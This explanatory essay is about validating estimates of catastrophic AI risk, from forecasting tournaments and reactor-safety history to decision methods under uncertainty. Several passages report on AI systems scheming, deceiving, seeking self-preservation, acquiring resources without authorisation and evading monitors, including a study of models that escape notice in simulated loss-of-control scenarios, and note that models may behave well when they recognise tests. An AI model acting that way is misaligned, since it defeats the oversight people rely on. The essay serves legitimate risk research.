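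The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The record therefore gives no reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk from AI to the other's. It also doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions is a small sample and many of them had nothing to do with AI.

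Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that predicts no change would also be correct about human extinction every time until extinction occurred, so success on questions like these is poor evidence of skill at forecasting unprecedented change.

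More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, that will favour the experts by a factor of nine, whereas if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09. The question of whether the century is safe has the same asymmetry, but here the forecasters will be alive to learn from either answer.

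### Choosing better early questions

Short-term questions would be better tests if their answers were more closely related to the risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100, then described plausible earlier events that would significantly change that estimate. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimate of extinction risk if it did or did not happen.

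A question has high value of information if its answer is expected to change the forecaster's estimate a lot. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%. One event would raise this to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls to about 9.5%, so the average change is one percentage point. Another event would raise the estimate only to 20% but has a 30% chance of happening, and without it the estimate falls to 5.7%. The average change is six points, so asking about the second event is more informative.

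McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. The popular questions are a fairly weak benchmark, because people often ask them for their own sake and not as clues to extinction. The sample of eight forecasters is also very small.

| Question from the interviews | Share of the maximum possible information |
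|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or services by 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power | 1.6% |
| Pathogens that could cause human extinction become feasible | 1.4% |

The second question has precise thresholds. For example, it resolves positively if AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best question from the websites scored 0.28%.

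Even the best question would provide only about a sixteenth of the information the forecasters lack. It is also a poor early warning, because many people would be dead by the time it resolved positively.

These scores measure what forecasters think would change their minds. A forecaster with a mistaken theory of the risk would choose the wrong events to watch and still give them high scores. Forecasters may also fail to update as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest comparing actual updates with predicted ones when questions begin to resolve in 2030, which would test both the forecasters and the questions.

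### Warning levels

Intelligence agencies have a more established way to watch for a rare event. They list the signs they would expect to see beforehand, then look for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt this method to AI. An *indicator* is a behaviour that could signal loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it has happened. They propose seven indicators:

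- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation
- drift in a model's behaviour over time.

The number and seriousness of the indications determine a warning level.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
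| 3 | Several incidents in real use that form a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Failure of control and of attempts to correct it, with harm on a large scale |

An indicator should hardly change an estimate of risk if it is almost as common in safe worlds as in those heading for catastrophe. Suppose AI systems would deceive people in some experiment in 99% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and 90% of the safe ones. Observing this would raise the odds of catastrophe by a factor of only 1.1. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere, so another isolated example should have little effect. Reaching Level 4 or 5 would be stronger evidence, because fewer safe worlds would get that far. But the levels are only descriptions, and a modeller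 would have to estimate how often each kind of world reaches them.

Incidents can also be hard to assign to a level. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, where Tkeshelashvili and colleagues work, applied the indicators to incidents from the summer of 2026 and found a worrying convergence of behaviours, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a controlled test, as Level 1 describes, but it reached a real company's systems, which fits the higher levels better.

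The analogy with intelligence work is also limited. An agency can compare its old warnings with the wars that did and didn't follow. AI analysts can do this only for incidents that people contained, which would show whether the levels predict small failures but not whether they predict a permanent loss of control.

### Testing one part at a time

Another approach is to validate part of a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest using uplift trials, which measure how much access to an AI system helps people do something dangerous. For example, researchers might randomly divide novice hackers into two groups, give only one access to the AI, and compare how many in each group complete a task.

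Such a trial tests a risk model only if the modellers make their prediction before seeing the result. Afterwards they can use the result to improve the model, but they can't count the improved model's fit to that result as a test. Trials will become more important as criminals start using AI routinely, because recent records of what they could do without it will be harder to find.

Trials need many participants to produce precise estimates. Suppose a model predicts that AI will raise a novice's chance of completing a task from 10% to 20%. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 10 succeed without AI and 20 succeed with it. The observed difference matches the prediction, but its standard error is 5 percentage points, so the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow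 to between 5 and 15 points.

Uplift trials mostly test models of misuse. For a model of ASI risk, researchers could run similar trials to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, how often monitors catch sabotage, or how long staff take to shut down an agent. But these trials would use systems weaker than an ASI, and a monitor that catches today's agents 95% of the time might almost never catch a superintelligent one.

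Testing each input also doesn't fully validate the model. Suppose trials show that each of six inputs is within 20% of its true value. If the errors all go the same way, the product of the inputs could be anywhere from 0.26 to 3 times the true figure. This would be a great improvement on present models of ASI risk, but the trials would not show whether the modellers had left out a seventh input or a different route to catastrophe.

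#### A score that predicts simulated failures

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test so far of a measure of loss-of-control risk. They gave 13 AI models 29 tasks to measure misaligned motives, the ability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three results to get an overall score, on the theory that a system needs all three to escape human control.

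The models then went through 400 longer cases in simulated environments, such as one system pursuing a hidden objective or several systems cooperating to get around a restriction. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring AI didn't notice.

Models with higher scores generally failed more often. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The first correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 13 models. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.54 to 0.95, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because five of the models belong to the same family, Alibaba's Qwen.

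Ability alone didn't explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, apparently because it was better at evading the monitor. This matters for procedures like SaferAI's, which rely on tests of ability. Huang and colleagues also lowered the failure rates by training or monitoring a model for the weaknesses that its score revealed. This is better evidence that the weaknesses help cause the failures than a correlation would be.

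However, Huang and colleagues built each scenario from the same list of behaviours used for the score, combining one motive, one ability and one form of evasion. The result therefore shows mainly that models that misbehave in short tests also misbehave in longer tests of the same behaviours. This has some value, because the score could have failed even this test. But failures with causes not on the list were unlikely to appear in the scenarios.

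Evaluation awareness could also make the score look more predictive than it is. If a model recognises both the short tasks and the simulations as tests, it may behave well in both. Its low score would then correctly predict a low failure rate in the simulations, but both numbers would understate how often it fails in real use. A stricter test would be to freeze the score's formula now and use it to predict real incidents involving future models.

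### Checks inside the model

Some checks need no evidence from outside the model. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes an input and sees how much the result changes. If a large change barely affects the result, a mistake in that input matters less.

Changing one input at a time can make important inputs look unimportant. In the Bostrom–Goertzel model, raising the weight on a treacherous turn from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 2 percentage points to the total risk, and raising the probability that containment fails after such a turn from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 1.5. Changing both adds 9.5 points, because each change increases the effect of the other.

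Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to deal with this. The analyst changes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect on the result across those orders.

| Order | Added by the weight | Added by the containment figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weight first | 2.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Containment figure first | 8.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |

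Jackson and colleagues suggest repeating this kind of analysis with inputs from different experts. If the inputs keep roughly the same order of importance, the model is at least internally coherent.

Carlsmith's chain of six premises does badly on a simple version of this check. Making a premise certain divides the total by that premise's probability, so the least likely premise matters most. That premise is timelines for Lifland and Wallace, alignment difficulty for Kokotajlo and Thorstad, high-impact failures for Tarsney and the anonymous engineer, and disempowerment for the superforecasters. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment tie in Carlsmith's own estimates. The multiplication may still be right, but we can't use the chain to tell which premise matters most without first choosing whose estimates to use.

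Analysts can also compare how models rank ways of reducing the risk. Two models might give risks of 2% and 20% but both rank safety research as the most effective option, followed by a review board and then confinement. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate estimate of the total risk. However, two random rankings of three options would match one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five options. A match on a longer list is therefore stronger evidence for the ranking, provided that the modellers didn't copy each other's assumptions.

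None of these checks can show that a model is true. A model that gave 5% for any inputs would be insensitive to errors in them, but it could still be wrong. The checks also would not have revealed that the yield prediction for the Castle Bravo nuclear test left out the contribution of lithium-7.

A more modest check is to list the model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, and review the model when an assumption fails. Jackson and colleagues prefer this to relying on a fixed schedule, because AI can change a lot between annual reviews. With such a list, users of the Bostrom–Goertzel model would have known to revisit its low weight on a treacherous turn once chatbots became fluent.

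### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers have faced a milder version of the same problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its error range of a factor of five in each direction would put the true figure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000.

At the time, US commercial reactors of the types the team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. This record was almost useless as a test. Even if the true risk were 1 in 67 per reactor per year, 300 times the estimate, there would still have been a 5% chance of no melts. The team therefore built up the estimate from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. They admitted they couldn't prove they had included every possible accident, but thought it unlikely they had missed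 one that would significantly change the risk.

#### The 1978 review

The commission later asked for an independent review. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that they couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

The reviewers found that the team had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once, and that this probably made the estimate too low. But the team had also raised the estimate by using some of the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer and by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The reviewers couldn't judge which errors were larger. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to check them.

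In a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*), the chairman, Harold Lewis, agreed that the study's findings might be right but said there was no way to measure whether they were. The commission stopped regarding the overall risk figure as reliable, according to a statement quoted by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power.

Others disagreed with the review about the size of the errors. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the estimates were most likely 12 times too high, though it finds the error bars too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, cites an electricity industry report that said the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so.

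#### The later record

In March 1979, six months after the review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of any core melt in the United States between the study's publication and the accident was less than 2%. At the top of the error range, the chance was less than 10%. The accident was therefore a reason to raise the estimate, but one event isn't enough to determine by how much.

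The United States has had roughly 100 reactors operating for most of the time since, about 5,000 reactor-years in total, and no other core has melted. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor per year. The study's whole error range falls within those limits, so after half a century the record is still too short to show whether 1 in 20,000 was a good estimate. Operators also made their reactors safer after Three Mile Island, so the later years don't test the risk the team estimated in 1975.

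Some of the study's less precise findings did better. The team had identified small leaks of coolant, human error and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) as important contributors to the risk. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators weren't paying enough attention to these problems. The accident at Three Mile Island involved all three.

Other findings held up less well. The team had concluded that earthquakes contributed very little to the risk, but the reviewers weren't convinced. In 2011, an earthquake and the tsunami it caused led to three core melts at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a common-cause failure on a much larger scale than a broken valve.

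The comparison somewhat supports using fault trees to decide what to study, as Barrett and Baum hoped to do with ASI-PATH. Lewis and colleagues thought the method was sound and could reveal how accidents might develop even where data were poor, provided that analysts stated the limits of their knowledge. But the comparison suggests that error ranges for ASI should be very wide, because the reviewers thought the reactor team was far too confident even though it had failure rates for individual parts and 200 reactor-years of experience.

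### What passing each test would establish

| Test | What passing would establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A century with ASI passes safely | Estimates close to 100% were probably wrong | Whether 1% or 10% was the better estimate |
| Forecasters are accurate on short-term questions | They are good at questions of that kind | Whether they are good at forecasting unprecedented events |
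| Early indicators appear as the model predicts | The first steps of the pathway are plausible | Whether the later steps follow |
| An uplift trial matches a prediction | One input is about right for the people and AI systems tested | The other inputs, and the effect of much stronger AI |
| A behavioural score predicts simulated failures | The score can rank current models by how often they fail such simulations | How models behave in real use, and how an ASI would behave |
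| The result barely moves when an input changes | An error in that input matters little if the model's structure is right | Whether the structure is right |
| Different experts' inputs give the same ranking | The model's priorities don't depend on which expert supplied the numbers | Whether the experts share a mistake |
| Different models rank interventions the same way | The ranking doesn't depend on the structure of one model | Whether the models share a mistake, and how large the risk is |

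## Using the result in a decision

Nobody has been able to test a model's estimate of ASI risk against the event it describes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore such estimates. They object to governments using them to justify restricting what people may do, but not to researchers making the estimates or companies using them.

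### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download. It would burden the people and companies that benefit from open models, and the government would owe them an explanation. A forecast that puts the risk at 10% is not an adequate explanation unless the forecasters can justify that number.

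A forecaster could base an estimate on similar past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The estimate could also come from a theory, as it does for asteroids. People have observed thousands of small impacts, and astronomers use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones happen. Physics and data on nuclear tests then indicate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

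Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only ask people to trust their record. But a good record on ordinary questions is a poor test of whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

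That number is so large mainly because the forecasters forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough. Roughly 1,000 of these would have true probabilities below 1%, and about five of those would happen, whereas the cautious forecaster's figures imply ten. But 100,000 is still far more than a person is likely to forecast carefully, so the conclusion holds.

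Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published figures are probably too high. People who believe that AI will be extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasters overlap with communities that worry about existential risk. Scoring may also push forecasts up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, so unsure forecasters may prefer the top of their range. This argument about incentives is weaker than the one about selection. As they explain in a note, the score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range rather than the median, and the mean is the right number to bet on, as it was for the insurer with a thousand machines.

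Narayanan and Kapoor think that correcting for model error doesn't make the numbers reliable. No model can supply the probability that it is wrong, so the corrected figure always contains a guess. Officials may then turn that figure back into a vague impression. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put P(doom) at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower.

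### Replies to the critique

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, so the dispute is about whether estimates of existential risk from AI are good enough for policy.

One reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by leaving them unstated. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The rule is worth its cost if half the risk, multiplied by $100 trillion, is more than $1 billion, which is true for any risk above 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below that threshold.

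Not everyone accepts this kind of reasoning. The blog post *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends choosing without probabilities, by proposing ideas, criticising them, and acting on the one that best survives criticism. Cremer and Kemp (2024) think decisions based on expected value are hard to justify under uncertainty. The calculation above is still useful as a criticism of the government's choice because it shows what someone would have to believe to reject the rule, though it doesn't show that the belief is false.

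Stating the belief as a number also lets other people criticise it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenario planning. When the forecast is about extinction, critics can instead challenge the probability of each step, as Carlsmith's reviewers did.

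Declining to give a probability doesn't make the risk zero. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but they leave the argument to a later essay. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is why they don't discuss reasons the estimates might be too low. But in aviation, the manufacturer has to show that its design is safe enough before passengers board, because the passengers bear the risk. People who think AI developers impose a risk on everyone else can argue for the same rule. The choice between these principles is political, and neither implies that the risk is small.

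*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident humanity would survive. Someone who accepts this doesn't need a precise estimate, because the conclusion is the same at 1% and 50%, but they do need a reason to think the chance isn't one in a million. The argument also doesn't settle which precautions are worth taking.

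Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against banning something mainly because a survey or model estimated the risk at 10%. Their argument is much less persuasive when applied to precautions that impose little burden, or to using a model to compare options.

### Better and worse methods

Anyone who uses these estimates should at least prefer those made with better methods. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. It informally rates ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility (how easily a small research group can use the method) and utility (how much the results help with policy and communication). The table gives the ratings for seven of the ten.

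| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts, for example by performance | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
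| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Beard and colleagues rated adapting an existing large-scale model, such as a climate model, high on every criterion except accessibility, but nobody has a tested large-scale model of ASI to adapt. Prediction markets, in which people trade on whether an event will happen, can't pay out after extinction, so Beard and colleagues suggest using them for near misses instead. All the sources they found on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

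They also found that researchers often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist. Writers on existential risk widely cite one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Someone who had read only one of them would not know how much the result depended on the inputs.

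Beard and colleagues attribute some of this to reputation. Researchers who admit uncertainty can look less credible, and setting out their reasoning makes their mistakes easier to find. People also seem to accept a number more readily from a famous person than from a group that includes that person.

Seth Baum, who helped to build ASI-PATH, summarises his response in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He noticed that the methods with the best results were generally the hardest to use, so a better estimate usually takes more work. Beard, Rowe and Fox replied in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020). They accepted the trade-off but maintained that the field could easily improve both the quality of its results and the ease of use of its methods.

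The ratings favor fault trees, which match or beat surveys on all four criteria, yet most published figures for AI come from surveys and individual opinions. For ASI, this advantage is smaller than it looks, because a fault tree's inputs would mostly come from the same people. But some improvements take little effort, such as stating the reasoning behind an estimate or spending a few hours on calibration training before giving one.

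Baum also suggests that quantifying a risk matters only when the answer affects a decision. An action that would reduce the risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

### When a ranking is enough

Different decisions need different amounts of accuracy. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, explain that comparing the costs and benefits of an action requires an accurate probability, while setting priorities may require only knowing which risk is larger. Getting groups to cooperate may take even less, such as an upper or lower limit that everyone accepts. Problems arise when someone produces a rough figure to draw attention to a risk and someone else uses it in a cost-benefit calculation.

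Suppose a catastrophe requires every condition in a chain. Intervention A would halve the probability of one condition, and intervention B would cut the probability of another by a fifth. Because the probability of catastrophe is the product of the conditions' probabilities, A would halve it and B would cut it by a fifth, whatever the other probabilities are.

| | Total risk is 10% | Total risk is 1% |
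|---|---|---|
| Removed by A | 5 percentage points | 0.5 points |
| Removed by B | 2 percentage points | 0.2 points |

Intervention A removes two and a half times as much risk as Intervention B in both cases, so two analysts who disagree by a factor of ten about the total risk can still agree on which intervention reduces it more.

They may still disagree about what to do, because interventions cost money. Suppose A is a long international pause in AI development that costs $2 trillion, and B is a research programme that costs $100 billion. If avoiding the catastrophe is again worth $100 trillion, each percentage point of risk removed is worth $1 trillion. With a total risk of 10%, A has a net benefit of $3 trillion and B has one of $1.9 trillion, so A is the better choice. With a total risk of 1%, A loses $1.5 trillion and B gains $0.1 trillion, so B is the better choice even though A still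 removes more risk.

A fixed limit has the same problem. If a regulator allows a project only when its risk is below 2%, the analyst who starts from 10% would reject it even with both interventions, which lower the risk to 4%, while the analyst who starts from 1% would allow it without either one.

A comment on *Probabilities, prioritization and Bayesian mindset* argues that a decision-maker who can halve a risk doesn't need to know that it is exactly 27.45%. That is right if halving the risk is free. Otherwise the level matters, unless the decision-maker only wants to make the best use of a fixed budget for reducing this risk. In the example, B removes eight times as much risk per dollar as A at either level of risk.

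#### Two routes instead of one

The ranking by risk removed is less reliable if the catastrophe can happen in more than one way. Suppose an OR gate joins two routes, a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control, and only one of them can happen. A halves the risk from takeover, B cuts the risk from gradual loss by a fifth, and neither affects the other route.

| Takeover | Gradual loss | Total | Removed by A | Removed by B |
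|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 points |
| 2% | 8% | 10% | 1 point | 1.6 points |

The total is 10% in both rows, but the better intervention changes. B is better whenever gradual loss is more than two and a half times as likely as takeover. A model that left out gradual loss would always rank A above B, so leaving out a route can make the ranking wrong as well as the total.

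#### Knowing what an intervention changes

Both examples assume we know how much A and B would achieve. If the pause (A) cut the probability of its condition by only 15%, B would remove more risk even in the simple chain. A published P(doom) doesn't help us estimate these effects, because it already accounts for whatever precautions its author expects people to take.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to explain the difficulty. If people were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the risk of extinction from asteroids would be near zero, but people would still need to deflect them. Analysts avoid this problem by estimating the risk without human action. They can't do that for AI, because without human action there would be no AI. It is also unclear what "no safety work" would mean, since companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.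 Beard and colleagues generally assume that people continue to reduce a risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. An analyst comparing A and B could make the same assumption, provided that both estimates use the same baseline.

### What the law asks for

Regulators are beginning to ask AI developers for this kind of analysis. The European Union's code of practice calls for both systemic risk modelling and systemic risk estimation. It also calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Jackson and colleagues describe risk modelling in general as mapping the paths from a hazard to harm, and risk estimation as attaching probabilities and sizes to the steps.

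California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and safeguards. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, a catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how they address severe harms and to report serious safety incidents. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq.

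None of these rules, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, requires a probability of existential catastrophe. The fifty deaths in California's definition of catastrophic risk are about one in 160 million of the world's population, so a developer could find a substantial risk under that definition without learning anything about extinction. The definition also might not cover gradual disempowerment, which could happen without deaths or measurable damage.

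Companies' own safety frameworks mostly set their limits in words or by what a system can do, not as probabilities of existential catastrophe. A typical limit is "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon, which Jackson and colleagues consider a sensible concern but too imprecise to enforce consistently. Individual employees, such as Hubinger of Anthropic, have given probabilities in the press, but these are personal estimates, not company risk assessments. A developer that calculated its own figure could apparently keep it private under these rules.

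A rule can also avoid using probabilities. Treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as intolerable, however likely each stockpile is to cause a disaster. A similar rule for AI might ban releasing any system that has broken out of a test environment. Inspectors could enforce that rule without agreeing on the risk of extinction. But someone would still have to decide what to ban, and the rule wouldn't show how dangerous the permitted systems are.

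### Ranges and robust choices

When a decision does depend on the level of risk, a range conveys the uncertainty better than a single number. Rowe and Beard cite a study that put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence. They warn that officials and journalists tend to turn ranges back into single numbers, for instance by taking the middle. Here the arithmetic midpoint is 3.5%, but the geometric midpoint is 0.08%, about 40 times lower, and the range alone gives no reason to prefer either.

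Rowe and Beard think a wide range of estimates is a reason to pay more attention when its upper end is 7% a year. They disagree with people who conclude from the range that nobody knows enough to act. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how confident its authors are. An ASI modeller could report "between 1% and 40%, with low confidence" instead of "5%".

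A range is enough for a decision if the best option is the same at both ends. With the costs and benefits in the chain example, and money for only one intervention, the choice is:

- neither, if the total risk is below 0.5%
- B, the research programme, if it is between 0.5% and about 6.3%
- A, the pause, if it is higher.

Someone who is confident that the risk is between 1% and 5% should choose B, wherever in that range it lies. Carlsmith's range of about 1% to 40% includes some risk levels that favor A and others that favor B. A decision-maker with that range could choose based on a weighted average of it, if they trust their weights.

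A decision-maker who doesn't trust any such weights can look for an option that does tolerably well under every model. One method is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best option under the same model. Suppose three models give total risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The table shows the net benefits in trillions of dollars.

| | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 1% | Risk is 10% | Largest regret |
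|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.95 | −1.5 | 3 | 1.95 |
| B | −0.08 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Option B has the smallest maximum regret. It is the best option under only one of the three models, but it is close to the best under the other two. This comparison does not require estimating how likely each model is to be right.

However, someone has to choose which models to include. A fourth model that put the risk at 50% would give A a net benefit of $23 trillion and B one of $9.9 trillion. B's largest regret would rise to $13.1 trillion, and A would become the robust choice. Adding Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate would have the same effect, even if everyone involved thought he was wrong. The method therefore works best when people can agree on which models are credible, and a report that uses it should show whether adding or removing a model changes the answer.

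Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a stricter test: governments should adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security at AI companies might pass, since it also protects against ordinary theft. B would fail unless the research had at least $100 billion of other benefits. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways wanted policies that also help if the risk is high. In the example, a government that did nothing because neither A nor B passed the test would give up $3 trillion if the risk turned out to be 10%.

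Governments could also fund B now and negotiate in advance the terms of a pause that would begin only if the evidence becomes more alarming. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's further recommendation that policymaking should respond faster to new evidence. The plan gives up less than an immediate pause if the risk is low, and leaves A available if the risk is high. But it depends on the warning arriving before the catastrophe, so it would protect people much better in a soft takeoff than in a hard one.
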